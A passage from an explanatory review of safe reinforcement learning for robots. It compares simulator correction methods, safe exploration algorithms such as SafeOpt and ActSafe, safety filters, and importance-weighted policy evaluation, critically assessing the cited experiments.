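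Informative movements are often forceful, which is a problem for a machine with a safety limit. The selected commands made the Go2 move faster and use high-torque gaits more often, including one in which all four legs leave the ground together. Sobanbabu and colleagues did not use the second stage on their humanoid robot, citing its complexity and the danger of its movements. An engineer could restrict the search to movements that an existing safe policy allows, but would then learn less from each run and would need a safe policy to begin with.

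### Learning the missing physics

Better parameter values cannot add the soft-close damper that the simulated drawer lacks. For missing physics, engineers can train a *residual model*, a learned correction for errors in the simulator's equations. The simulator still provides most of the prediction, so the residual model needs to learn only the remaining error.

Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, correct the action before it enters the simulator. Their corrected simulator computes

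next state = f(s, a + Δ(s, a)),

where f is the original simulator and Δ is a neural network called the *delta-action model*. If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, a simulated robot may be able to jump when the real one cannot. The network then learns to weaken the leg commands, so that the simulated jump fails too.

The method has four steps. A policy first learns to imitate human movements in the ordinary simulator. The real robot then runs that policy while sensors and motion-capture cameras record its state. Next, the delta-action model trains by reinforcement learning. The simulated robot starts in a recorded state, and the model receives a reward when its corrected action brings the robot close to the next recorded state. Finally, the policy trains further in the corrected simulator. The real robot runs the resulting policy without the delta-action model, which only serves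 to make the simulation more realistic.

Gao and colleagues tested the idea by training in one simulator and treating a second as the real robot. They replayed the second simulator's movements in the first and measured the average position error of the robot's body parts after one second.

| Correction to the training simulator | Position error after 1 second |
|---|---|
| None | 80.8 mm |
| Fitted parameters | 77.6 mm |
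| Learned correction to the next state | 68.1 mm |
| Learned correction to the action | 37.9 mm |

Fitting parameters barely helped, as one would expect when most of the error comes from physics that no parameter describes. In a further test on the hardest movements, policies trained with fitted parameters had an error of 165 mm, compared with 148 mm for policies from the uncorrected simulator. The action correction reduced the error to 129 mm.

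Correcting the simulation of all 23 joints of the real robot, a Unitree G1 humanoid, would have needed more than 400 recorded movements, but the motors overheated and two robots broke. Gao and colleagues therefore recorded 100 movements and corrected only the four ankle joints, where the G1's mechanical linkage is hard to simulate. The position error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick and from 159 to 112 mm for a balancing movement that was not in the data, so the correction carried over to at least one new movement. The real-robot comparison covers only these two movements and did not test a simulator with fitted parameters.

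An action correction can fix a simulator error only if some other action would produce the missing effect. For example, changing the ankle torque can imitate a weak ankle motor, but not a gust of wind against the robot's chest. A single network also gives only one correction for each state and action, with no estimate of how uncertain that correction is.

Yu and Liu address both points with Neural Fidelity Calibration. They model the real system as

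next state = simulator with parameters ψ + residual φ + noise,

and estimate a joint posterior over ψ and φ. The residual includes errors in the robot's motion and in its map of the terrain. Estimating the two together matters because a recording may not reveal which of them caused an error. If the simulator has no residual, friction or mass has to absorb everything that is missing.

They tested the method on a Jackal, a four-wheeled robot, with its front-left axle broken. The robot collected the data itself while driving. When a detector flagged unusual behaviour, the program estimated the posterior from the latest two seconds of driving, drew simulators from it and trained the policy further in them. On snow, it estimated almost no damping at the broken wheel, as expected of a wheel that spins freely.

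On rough outdoor terrain, each version of the policy attempted 27 laps of a figure-eight course:

- With further training on real data alone, the robot completed 26% of the laps.
- With fitted parameters but no residual, it completed 52%.
- With both, it completed 70%.

The last two figures correspond to 14 and 19 laps, a difference that could be due to chance. But removing the residual lowered the reward in all ten combinations of robot and terrain that Yu and Liu tried in simulation, so the residual probably helped on the real robot too.

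A posterior over residuals could be especially useful for pessimistic training. Simulators with different residuals would disagree where the missing physics is uncertain, so the penalty could respond to errors that it misses when all the simulators share them. Yu and Liu did not test this. They trained for high average reward over the posterior and, to make learning easier, used a second policy that could move the sampled simulators closer to the average. That step would be risky with a safety limit because it removes extreme cases that the data have not ruled out.

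### Fitting the simulator to the policies trained in it

All the methods so far reduce prediction error on recorded data. A simulator can predict well on average and still be wrong in a few states that a policy will learn to exploit. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose a different objective:

minimise over simulators M̂ the maximum over policies π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|.

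V_π(M) is the expected total reward of policy π on the real system M, and V_π(M̂) is its expected total reward in the simulator M̂. One algorithm looks for the policy with the largest difference between V_π(M) and V_π(M̂), and another changes the simulator to reduce that difference. Simulator errors that do not affect any policy's reward do not add to the difference. For example, a simulator for a robot in a room with a flickering television does not have to predict the picture.

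Dann and colleagues state the objective for rewards, but it also applies to costs, which add up over a run in the same way. Suppose the real and simulated costs differ by at most 1.2 for every policy under consideration. If the cost limit is 2, any of these policies with a simulated cost of 0.8 or less is safe on the real system, including policies not yet trained. The absolute value makes the objective stricter than safety requires, since only underestimating the cost is dangerous.

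Searching through all policies directly would be too slow. Dann and colleagues prove that, if future reward changes smoothly with the state,

largest difference in reward ≤ γL × E.

L limits how fast the expected future reward changes between states, as in the bound of As and colleagues. E is the largest total discounted prediction error that any policy can accumulate over a run. For γ = 0.9, L = 1 and an error of 0.2 at every step, E is 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2 and the bound is 1.8, the same as the penalty in the earlier example.

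Finding E is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's own error. This suggests a practical procedure:

1. Fit the simulator to the data collected so far.
2. Train a *critic*, a network that learns to distinguish real next states from simulated ones, to estimate where the simulator is wrong.
3. Train a policy to visit those places and run it on the real system.
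4. Add the new data and repeat.

In one set of experiments, Dann and colleagues started from data with few examples of difficult events such as ground contact. Compared with ordinary fitting, their method reduced the prediction error for such events by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20 in five simulated tasks. On a pendulum, it reduced the error in the sensitive states from 0.178 to 0.081 but lost accuracy in states where it mattered less, so the average error over all states rose from 0.055 to 0.076.

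They then trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators. Policies trained in the policy-aware simulator came close to the best possible reward in all four tasks. Training failed in three of the four when the simulator was fitted in the ordinary way to data from a reward-seeking policy. The simulators differed in both their objective and how their data was collected, so the comparison tests the two changes together.

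The "real" system in these experiments was another simulator, and each method took a million steps in it. A robot that takes 50 steps a second would have to run continuously for about five and a half hours to take that many. The bigger obstacle is the policy in step 3, which is designed to go where the simulator is least reliable. If a machine has a safety limit, nobody knows whether it would stay within that limit in those places. The procedure would need a limit on exploration, and its guarantee would then cover only the policies that stay within the explored region.

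This approach mainly helps when training exploits a simulator's errors, which makes its predictions too optimistic. It can also help when pessimism rules out every policy, if the penalty falls with the error in the states those policies visit.

### Did the experiments measure safety?

None of the real-robot experiments above had a cost limit. Sobanbabu and colleagues measured errors in jumping, speed and tilt. Gao and colleagues measured how closely the robot followed a movement. Yu and Liu came closest to measuring safety, because they counted a lap as a success only if the robot did not roll over or need human help. But a robot that missed a waypoint also failed the lap, so the success rate does not show how often the robot rolled over. They also measured sudden changes in the robot's rotation, which their full method reduced by 88% on rough terrain compared with further training on real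 data alone.

A smaller task error suggests that the simulator has become more accurate, but not that the robot is safer. With a more accurate simulator, the policy may make the robot drive faster or jump further, which could bring it closer to its limits. Accuracy may also have improved in common situations but not in the rare ones that cause harm.

Xiao, He and colleagues (2023) proposed SafeDPA, a framework that combines adaptive policies with safe reinforcement learning. But no experiment described here has shown that improving a simulator can produce a policy that passes the safety test on a task where every policy had failed it. The argument that it can rests on the mathematics of the penalty and on evidence that simulators can become more accurate.

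### Accuracy depends on the policy

Critics can object that a fitted simulator is reliable only for the policies that produced its data. Recordings of a car driving slowly contain little information about skidding, so a simulator that predicts every recording perfectly may still be inaccurate for a policy that drives faster.

Evidence from a different field supports this objection. In *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026) studied an Amazon inventory simulator that replays past demand, prices and delivery times to compute how stock would have changed under a different ordering policy. They compared its output with two real deployments, which covered about 20,000 and 100,000 products. In the first, the simulator matched reality better for products that had used the new policy than for products still under the old one. It also predicted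 sales well but individual orders poorly. A single accuracy figure for a simulator can therefore be misleading if it is reported without the policy and quantity it applies to.

The same study also has evidence in favor of simulation. Wang and colleagues trained one forecasting model on simulated runs of the new policy and another on real data from earlier policies, then used both to predict how much stock would arrive at the warehouses under the new policy. The model trained on simulated data had lower errors in both deployments, by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points in one and 12.5 to 18.7 in the other, even though the simulation was imperfect. Average arrivals were supposed to stay within the warehouses' capacity, a constraint much like a cost limit, but the study measured forecast errors, not whether arrivals met that constraint.

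Engineers can also repeat the measurements after each round of training. They run the new policy on the real system, record where the simulator fails, and refit it, as SimOpt does. This works for task performance, but with a safety limit, the first run of each new policy has to be safe before its data can improve the simulator. Small policy changes between rounds make that easier because each new policy stays close to the states that the previous data covered.

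### Restricting the policy instead of the simulator's errors

A further objection is that better physics may be unnecessary. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a soft robotic fish in a deliberately crude simulator. A single motor bends the fish's tail from side to side. The simulator calculates the water's force from the fish's speed at that instant and ignores the wake from earlier strokes.

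This simplification creates an error for training to exploit. The peak speed of the tail is

v = A × 2πf,

where A is the size of the stroke and f is its frequency, and the simulated thrust grows with v². A stroke of 30 degrees once a second and a stroke of 3 degrees ten times a second have the same peak speed, so the simulator cannot distinguish their thrust. Without restrictions, the policy learned the rapid flutter, although the measurements behind the simulator covered mainly slower strokes of 1 to 4 per second.

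Maloney and colleagues kept the simulator and restricted the policy. The policy sets the size, shape and frequency of a regular stroke, with an upper limit on the frequency, instead of controlling the motor directly. In simulation, 97% of the power in the tail's velocity was then at frequencies below 4 strokes per second, compared with 44% without the restriction.

The restricted policy worked on the real fish without further training. In an outdoor pool, the fish came within 5 cm of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed trials and in 5 of 8 trials with disturbances such as a push or stirred water. It came within 20 cm in 13 of the undisturbed trials and 7 of the disturbed ones. It missed all four targets that lay to the side and slightly behind, at 90 to 120 degrees, because it could not turn tightly enough. The policy worked even though later measurements showed that the motor model used in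 training was far from accurate.

The study does not prove that the restriction was needed for success on the real fish. Maloney and colleagues never ran an unrestricted policy on it, so the flutter might have worked too. The experiments also had no safety limit, and a miss in a pool does no harm.

Even so, restricting the policy makes sense under Dann and colleagues' objective, because having fewer policies to choose from can only reduce the largest difference between simulation and reality or leave it unchanged. But the restriction may exclude every safe policy, for example by ruling out an emergency manoeuvre.

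The fish also shows that restricting a policy does not remove the need for measurement. The team still had to measure the tail's stiffness and fit 15 coefficients for the water forces to know which strokes the simulator could predict. In early attempts, some combinations of fitted coefficients and mass distribution made the simulated fish swim backwards. The team fixed this by taking the mass distribution from the design drawings and holding it constant during the fit.

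### When no safe samples remain

Xue and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dynamics Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Misspecified Simulator* that traditional methods assume simulated and real transitions agree. When the simulator is poor, this leaves only a limited *trust region*, the part of the simulator's output that a learning algorithm can rely on. If that region contains no safe samples, the resulting policy may be dangerous.

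Suppose a simulator models a car's brakes incorrectly. An algorithm that discards every simulated step inconsistent with reality would discard the steps with hard braking. The remaining data might show the car accelerating and steering but never stopping in time, so the algorithm could not learn to drive safely from them.

Xue and colleagues propose DASaR, a method that corrects the learning signals instead of the simulator's physics. It uses *inverse dynamics*, which means working out the action that leads from one state to the next. In the example, an inverse model of the real car could show that a stop that takes light braking in the simulator takes full braking in reality. DASaR uses this information to relabel the rewards and costs of simulated steps. The estimated long-term reward and cost then match those on the real system more closely, which makes more of the simulated data usable.

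The estimated long-term costs may still be too low, so DASaR also raises them where they are uncertain. Xue and colleagues report that it balanced safety and reward well across simulators with different degrees of error. DASaR is an option when correcting the simulator is impractical, but it still depends on knowledge of the real dynamics. Raising the cost estimates is also a form of pessimism, so it may again leave no policy that passes.

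## The case for learning on the real system within safety limits

Fitting parameters, learning missing physics and correcting cost estimates all require measurements of the real system. Supporters of safe online learning conclude that the policy should learn on the real system, as long as every run stays within the safety limit.

The main argument for learning on the real system is that only the real system includes what the simulator is missing. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) argues that learning in the real world can close the sim-to-real gap. When a robot pulls a real drawer, the soft-close damper affects the result even if no engineer knew about it. The operators can measure how much the pull counts against the safety limits without working out the cause.

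For some systems, engineers have no good simulator to improve. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) describes doctors who must choose a pattern of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal cord injury. They can only learn the effect of a new pattern by trying it, and a bad one may be painful. But similar patterns tend to have similar effects, so the doctors can start near a pattern they know is safe and work outwards.

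According to *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016), engineers often tune a robot by hand on the real machine when it contains parts that are hard to model, such as computer vision. This is slow and can be dangerous. For such robots, a method that chooses the next setting safely would replace a risky practice already in use.

Supporters also argue that online learning can adapt to changes that no simulator modeled. For example, a self-driving car's surroundings change after its training ends, and the car must avoid collisions while it adapts.

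### How a safe set grows

The *safe set* contains the settings or policies that current knowledge shows to be within the limit. It starts with at least one that engineers already have reason to accept as safe, and each real run may add others. Sui and colleagues developed an algorithm called SafeOpt that expands the set in this way.

Suppose a car's policy has one adjustable parameter, its speed, and the cost limit is 2. Assume that measurements contain no noise and that the cost has a known Lipschitz constant of 1, so changing the speed by 1 unit changes the cost by at most 1. A measurement at speed x then shows that another speed x′ is safe if

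cost at x + 1 × |x′ − x| ≤ 2.

The engineer begins at speed 1 and always tests the highest speed certified so far:

| Speed tested | Measured cost | Slack | Highest speed certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.3 |
| 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 3.6 |

The steps get shorter as the cost approaches the limit. If the cost at speed 3.6 is exactly 2, no slack remains and the safe set stops growing. With a Lipschitz constant of 2, the engineer could have certified speeds only up to 1.75 from the first measurement and would have needed more tests. If the constant is too low, the engineer might certify an unsafe speed.

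Real measurements are noisy, so a single run does not reveal the exact cost. SafeOpt therefore uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts the value of an unknown function at every point and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The standard deviation is small near the measured points and grows with distance from them. The confidence interval at each point is

predicted value ± √β × standard deviation.

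The number β sets the width of the intervals. Sui and colleagues choose it so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains the true value in every round. Here δ is the chance of failure that the engineer accepts. SafeOpt then certifies x′ if

upper end of the cost interval at x + L × distance from x to x′ ≤ d.

Sui and colleagues state the rule for a value that must stay above a threshold, so the signs here are reversed. Suppose a few runs at speed 2.5 show only that the cost lies between 1.0 and 1.4. The engineer must assume 1.4, and can then certify speeds only up to 3.1 instead of 3.3. More runs at 2.5 might narrow the interval to 1.15–1.25 and raise the highest certified speed to 3.25. Repeating a test at the same speed can therefore enlarge the safe set.

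SafeOpt never tests a setting outside the safe set. Within the set, it considers settings that might be the best or whose results might enlarge the set, and tests the one with the widest confidence interval. Ordinary optimisation methods that also use Gaussian processes may test any setting that looks promising. The one that Sui and colleagues used for comparison tested unsafe settings in their experiments.

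They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every test is safe and SafeOpt eventually finds a setting within a chosen distance ε of the best reachable one. A setting is reachable if a chain of certified steps leads to it from the start. In the speed example, speed 6 might be safe and better, but SafeOpt cannot reach it if the speeds in between break the limit.

Later versions made the method more practical. In the original, safety means that performance never falls below a threshold. Berkenkamp and colleagues separated safety from performance, because a robot controller can follow its target closely on average and still overshoot dangerously. Their version allows several safety limits at once, and they used it to tune controllers on a four-rotor drone. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) removed the need to specify a Lipschitz constant, relying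 on the confidence intervals alone. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that several popular variants do the same.

SafeOpt can also waste tests, because it expands the safe set in every direction, including directions already known to be worse. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes a method that expands the set only where the best setting might lie. For example, if the engineer knows that driving very slowly cannot be best, the method does not need to explore very low speeds.

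### From a few settings to a whole policy

As and colleagues say that methods of this kind learn safely and efficiently on real systems, but only when the policy has few parameters, such as a PID controller, a standard industrial controller with three adjustable numbers. The neural networks in their own image-based experiments had 750,000 parameters, far too many to explore by testing one setting and then its neighbours.

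Their algorithm, ActSafe, learns a model of the dynamics instead of a direct map from parameters to cost. A single run then provides information about every policy that would visit similar states. The algorithm assumes that

next state = f*(s, a) + random noise,

where f* is unknown. The reward and cost functions are known. A run, or *episode*, lasts T steps, and its costs add up without discounting.

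**Plausible models.** After each episode n, ActSafe fits a Gaussian process to all the data so far. For every state and action, the Gaussian process gives a predicted next state and an uncertainty σ_n. A model f is plausible if its prediction is always within β_n × σ_n of the Gaussian process's prediction. ActSafe keeps only the models that have passed this test after every episode so far, so the set of plausible models never grows.

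**Worst-case cost.** The pessimistic cost of a policy π is

P_n(π) = the highest expected cost of π under any plausible model.

If f* is among the plausible models, the real cost cannot exceed P_n(π). Simulator training is pessimistic in the same way, but here each real run can reduce the pessimism.

**The safe set.** A new policy π joins the set after episode n if the set already contains a policy π′ for which

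P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

This is the rule from the speed example, with P_n(π′) in place of the measured cost and D in place of the distance between speeds. D is an upper limit on how much the costs of the two policies can differ. It is the expected sum, over the steps of a run of π′, of

min(L_c × Δ, 2C_max) + T × C_max × min(L_f × Δ/σ, 1).

Δ is the difference between the two policies' actions in the current state, C_max is the highest possible cost of a step, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. L_c and L_f are the Lipschitz constants of the cost and the dynamics. The first term covers the immediate effect of choosing a different action, and the second covers later costs, because a different action may lead to a different state.

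D can be very strict. For example, an episode might have 10 steps, with C_max, L_c and L_f all equal to 1 and σ equal to 0.1. If the policies' actions differ by only 0.001 at every step, the first term adds up to 0.01 and the second to 1. The new policy then needs 1.01 of slack, about half of a cost limit of 2, although its real cost may be almost the same as the old policy's.

As and colleagues acknowledge that this rule is hard to apply when states and actions are continuous. Their practical version accepts any policy whose worst-case cost under the current models is at most d. They describe the resulting set as a conservative version of the original, but a policy can pass this test without being close to any earlier safe policy. The safety argument depends only on the worst-case cost, not on that closeness.

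### Exploring first, then pursuing reward

ActSafe works in two stages:

1. From the safe set, it selects the policy expected to visit the states and actions where the model is most uncertain. In predicting where a policy will go, it uses whichever plausible model leads to the most uncertainty.
2. The real system runs that policy for one episode.
3. The new data update the model, the plausible models and the safe set.
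4. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe stops exploring for its own sake and looks for the safe policy with the highest reward.

The first stage matters because a system that only pursues reward may never reach the edge of the safe set. Suppose the car's speeds are certified as safe up to 2.5. Speed 2 earns the most reward in that range, but 3.5 would earn more. A method that only pursues reward keeps driving at 2, never tests 2.5, and so never certifies 3.5. ActSafe would test the less familiar speeds even though they earn less at first.

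### What the theorem guarantees

The main result, Theorem 4.8, has two parts. The first guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy ActSafe runs has an expected cost of at most d on the real system. A single episode can still have a cost above d.

The proof is by induction on the order in which policies join the safe set. The initial policies are safe by assumption. The rule adds a new policy π only if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies P_n(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d. The real cost of π′ is at most P_n(π′), and the real cost of π exceeds that of π′ by at most D(π, π′). The real cost of π is therefore at most d, so π is safe too.

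The second part concerns reward. After n* episodes of exploration, the policy in the safe set with the highest worst-case reward is within ε of the best policy in a reachable set. That set contains the policies that H rounds of expansion would certify if every cost had to leave a margin of ε below the limit. The number n* is the smallest that satisfies

n*/(γ × β⁴) ≥ (H + 1) × T⁶ × C⁴ × K/ε².

The symbols mean the following:

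- γ is the most information that n* episodes could provide about the dynamics, and β is the width factor of the confidence intervals.
- H is the number of rounds of expansion, and T is the length of an episode.
- C depends on the number of state variables and on the largest possible reward, cost and initial uncertainty.
- K also grows with the number of state variables, and it compares the initial uncertainty with the noise.

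Exploring where the model is uncertain eventually makes its cost predictions accurate to within ε for every policy in the safe set. Policies just outside the set then pass the test and join it, and after H rounds the safe set includes the whole reachable set. This works only if γ × β⁴ grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and whether it does depends on how smooth the dynamics are.

The formula is more useful for showing that learning ends than for predicting when. Doubling the episode length T multiplies the right-hand side by 64, and at 1,000 steps T⁶ alone is 10¹⁸.

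As with SafeOpt, the guarantee of near-optimal reward covers only what is reachable from the start. If an engineer's only safe policy is to park the car, the engineer could be left with policies that barely move it.

### ActSafe's experiments

The experiments closest to the theory used Gaussian processes on two small simulated tasks. In one, a motor had to swing a pendulum upright without exceeding a rotation speed of 6, and the cost limit was 0. In the other, a cart had to swing up a pole while staying near the centre of its track. Each method explored for ten episodes and then used its learned model to plan the swing-up.

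ActSafe incurred no cost while exploring. A version without pessimism, which trusted the model's average prediction, broke the limit, and so did OPAX, an exploration method with no safety rule. Pessimism therefore kept exploration within the limit in these tasks, but it also left ActSafe with a lower final reward than the other two. The implementation only approximated the worst-case cost, using a finite sample of simulated trajectories.

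As and colleagues then tested ActSafe in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. The robot saw only camera images. Gaussian processes do not scale well to such data, so ActSafe used several neural networks and treated their disagreement as uncertainty. It added a multiple of this disagreement to the cost, much as SPiDR does. As and colleagues tuned the multiplier by experiment.

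The cost limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. ActSafe broke the limit much less than the three other methods tested, though one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. In harder versions of the tasks, where the robot received little reward until it was near success, ActSafe did far better than a version that only pursued reward, which supports the argument for exploring first.

Safety limits do not always slow learning. In a cart-and-pole task with sparse rewards, ActSafe explored for 1 million steps, while OPAX, which had no safety limits, needed 1.25 million to find an optimal policy. As and colleagues suggest that the limit helped by keeping ActSafe in a smaller region, where it found rewarding states sooner.

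### The unsafe warm-up

In the image-based experiments, each run began with an unsafe warm-up of 200,000 steps, during which the robot collected data and was not penalised for violations. As and colleagues explain that a neural network with random initial weights cannot ensure safety without some prior knowledge. They compare the warm-up to collecting data in a controlled, supervised setting.

The warm-up was only 4% of the 5 million training steps, but it equaled 200 full episodes. A real robot that takes 50 steps a second would need about 67 minutes to complete it. If the robot might damage itself or injure someone in that time, the risk matters even though the warm-up is a small share of training.

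These results therefore show that ActSafe can greatly reduce violations once it has data that may have come from unsafe behaviour, but they do not show that it is safe throughout learning. The theorem, by contrast, requires a policy that is safe from the first episode. The pendulum and cart experiments are better evidence for safety from the start, but their tasks are much simpler.

The image-based version also lacks a formal guarantee after the warm-up. Its safety depends on the tuned multiplier and on the solver, and As and colleagues say they cannot formally satisfy the solver's assumptions. The solver uses a *logarithmic barrier*, a penalty that grows without bound as a policy approaches the limit. When they replaced it with a more common solver, the robot broke the limit during learning despite the same warm-up. So good uncertainty estimates are not enough if the solver can return a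 policy that fails the pessimistic test.

### Does online learning keep up with change?

As and colleagues also tested a change in dynamics. The robot trained for 300,000 steps in one simulated environment, then continued training after they changed its motor gearing and the damping of the floor. This imitates a move from a simulator to a real system, with the first environment replacing the warm-up. Without both pessimism and the barrier solver, the robot did not always stay within the limit after the switch. Pessimism sometimes reduced the reward.

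This experiment supports the claim that online learning can adapt, but the theorem does not cover such a change because it assumes that f* stays the same throughout. The theoretical version of ActSafe permanently rules out any model that conflicts with the data from one episode, and it never removes a policy from the safe set. If a car's tyres wear down, ActSafe may have already discarded the model that now describes the car best. The safe set may also contain policies that drive at speeds that were safe only on new tyres.

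Engineers can handle some changing conditions by measuring them. Berkenkamp and colleagues include such conditions as extra inputs, which they call *context variables*. On their quadrotor, the context was the flying speed, and what the algorithm learned at one speed helped it choose safe settings for another. The same approach could work for a robot's load or a motor's temperature, but it doesn't protect against changes that nobody measures.

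### Safety filters

ActSafe restricts which policies may run, whereas a *safety filter* allows any policy but corrects its unsafe actions before the system executes them. For example, if a policy tells a car to accelerate towards a wall, the filter might make the car brake. The main advantage of a filter is that engineers can add it to an existing learning algorithm that has no safety features of its own. Filters also usually enforce a limit at every step, which is stricter than limiting the average amount of safety violation per run.

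But a filter can keep a system safe and still stop it from learning. According to As and colleagues, it can make exploration arbitrarily bad. For example, a filter might stop a car whenever it comes within 1 metre of an obstacle. If the only route to the goal is a gap 1.5 metres wide, the car will stop at the gap every time. Its data will contain no successful passes, so it will never learn that driving through slowly would have been safe.

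ATACOM (Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold) is a filter that addresses part of this problem by reshaping the available actions instead of blocking some of them. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) explains the idea with the example of a sphere, where a point stays on the surface if its velocity is always tangent to it. ATACOM represents a safety limit as a surface and converts every action into a movement along it.

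Many limits, such as "stay at least 10 cm from the wall", describe a region and not a surface. ATACOM therefore adds a variable μ for the remaining distance to the limit. If k(s) ≤ 0 is the safety rule, the surface consists of all combinations for which

k(s) + μ = 0.

Moving towards the limit reduces μ. As μ approaches zero, ATACOM scales down the part of the action that points towards the limit, but does not restrict movement parallel to the limit. It also compensates for motion caused by the robot's momentum, and pushes the robot back if it crosses the limit.

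As a side effect, the original version also scaled down movement away from a nearby limit. A robot that had come close to a wall therefore had trouble leaving and spent more of its training there.

Magliano, Liu and colleagues fixed this in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (July 2026). Their filter calculates whether an action would bring the robot closer to each limit and ignores the limits the robot would move away from. Suppose a robot arm is close to the edge of a table and the policy commands a speed of 1 metre per second. The old filter might allow only 0.1 metres per second in either direction, while the new one would allow 0.1 towards the edge and the full speed away from it.

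They tested the change in simulation with two robot arms playing air hockey and a quadrotor following a moving target around an obstacle. Each experiment used 15 random seeds. With the new filter, the robots learned faster and generally performed better in the end. Violations were mostly similar or lower, except early in training, when the looser filter allowed more movement. An ordinary learning algorithm without the filter could not learn the harder air hockey task, so a well-designed filter can help learning as well as restrict it.

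The filter still needs much of the knowledge that an inaccurate simulator lacks. Magliano and colleagues write that the safety guarantee assumes a perfect model and perfect constraints. In their air hockey experiments, fast movements caused small violations because the filter's model left out the motor torques and the low-level controller. Robohub adds that a digital controller acts only at intervals, so some violation remains even with the right model, although shortening the intervals reduces it.

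A rule that covers only the next step may also miss dangers that develop over many steps. Robohub gives the example of an animal that avoids each predator but lets the group surround it, at which point it may have no safe action left.

Another version of ATACOM learns the constraints from data, which requires less prior knowledge but brings back the warm-up problem. In one air hockey task, Magliano and colleagues removed the initial unconstrained trajectories, learned the constraint directly and fixed the safety threshold. This gave the best combination of learning speed and safety, and they attribute most of the safety gain to the shorter unconstrained phase. They have not yet tested the directional filter on a real robot, but they note that an earlier version of ATACOM has fine-tuned policies on real air hockey robots.

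### Making safe exploration cheaper to compute

Gaussian processes are hard to use for learning on board a robot because the computing time for an exact update grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (September 2026) proposed the algorithm CoLSafe-MDP, which avoids this growth, in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*.

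Their example is a rover exploring Mars with little computing power. The map is a grid, and the effects of the rover's actions on its position are predictable, but it must take measurements to determine which cells are safe or scientifically valuable. SafeOpt can test any certified setting immediately, whereas the rover has to drive to each cell. CoLSafe-MDP therefore adds a cell to the safe set only if the rover can reach it safely and return. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) applies the same requirement to systems with more complicated motion.

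CoLSafe-MDP replaces the Gaussian process with a *Nadaraya–Watson estimator*, a weighted average of nearby measurements. In its simplest form, the estimate for a cell is the average of all measurements within a distance λ of it. The program stores running totals for every cell, and a new measurement changes only the totals of cells within that distance, so the time for each update does not grow as the rover collects more data.

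The error of an estimate is, with high probability, at most

L × λ + a noise term.

The noise term shrinks as measurements accumulate, but L × λ remains because the average includes neighbouring cells whose true values may differ. Murali and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the rover never enters an unsafe cell and eventually follows a near-optimal policy within the safe region. The proof requires a known safe starting area and a known Lipschitz constant.

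The guarantee on reward can be loose. The final policy's total reward may fall short of the best by as much as 2b/(1 − γ), where γ is now the discount factor and b is an error bound that must be larger than L × λ. In the grid experiments, L was 0.08, λ was 1 and γ was 0.99, so the bound on the shortfall is more than 16. If each step earns at most 1, the highest possible total is 100.

They compared CoLSafe-MDP with SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. On random grids of 20 × 20 cells, both earned similar rewards without a violation, and CoLSafe-MDP needed far less computing time. They then used real terrain data from a Mars orbiter and treated slopes steeper than 29 degrees as unsafe:

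| Method | Time to explore | Time to pursue reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLSafe-MDP | 0.79 s | 35.04 s | 0 |
| SNO-MDP | 10.73 s | 75.85 s | 1 |

Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 safe cells on this terrain, nearly three times as many as SNO-MDP's 674. The figure of 1,979 cannot be right, because the map they describe has only 40 × 40 = 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe. Even with a correct count, the comparison would be uneven, because they ran SNO-MDP with a rule that ends its exploration early. The saving in computing time is more convincing, since it follows from the design of the estimator and also appears on the random grids.

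CoLSafe-MDP saves computation, but it expands its safe set more cautiously than SNO-MDP and needs more real measurements to do so. A rover with a slow processor and plenty of time may benefit from this tradeoff. When a patient has to undergo every test, or a race car may crash, extra computing is usually better than extra runs.

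## The case for combining simulator training with real data

When real runs are scarce and computing is plentiful, engineers can train policies in simulation and use data from the real system to decide which of them may run, or for how long. If that decision does not depend on the simulator, an error in the simulator leads to a poor candidate policy instead of an accident.

The methods differ in how much a new policy may do on the real system before anyone knows it is safe. The strictest method keeps the policy off the real system until it has passed a test.

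### Testing a policy before it runs

Suppose a safe policy already controls the real system and engineers have trained a replacement in simulation. Running the replacement just to measure its cost would be risky. Dejavu, a method by Tangri and Calliess, estimates that cost from recordings of the current policy. They call the current policy the *baseline* and the replacement the *candidate*.

The estimate uses *importance weighting*. A recorded action counts for more if the candidate would take it more often than the baseline does, and for less if the candidate would take it less often. Its weight is

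candidate's probability of the action / baseline's probability of the action.

For example, a car approaches an obstacle and can either brake or swerve:

| Action | Real cost | Baseline's probability | Candidate's probability | Weight | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Swerve | 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

The baseline's average cost is 1.4. The weighted costs average 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 7.5 = 2, exactly the candidate's average cost. This calculation doesn't require running the candidate or modeling how the car skids. Both policies drive the same car, so the unknown dynamics affect both in the same way, and only the action probabilities differ.

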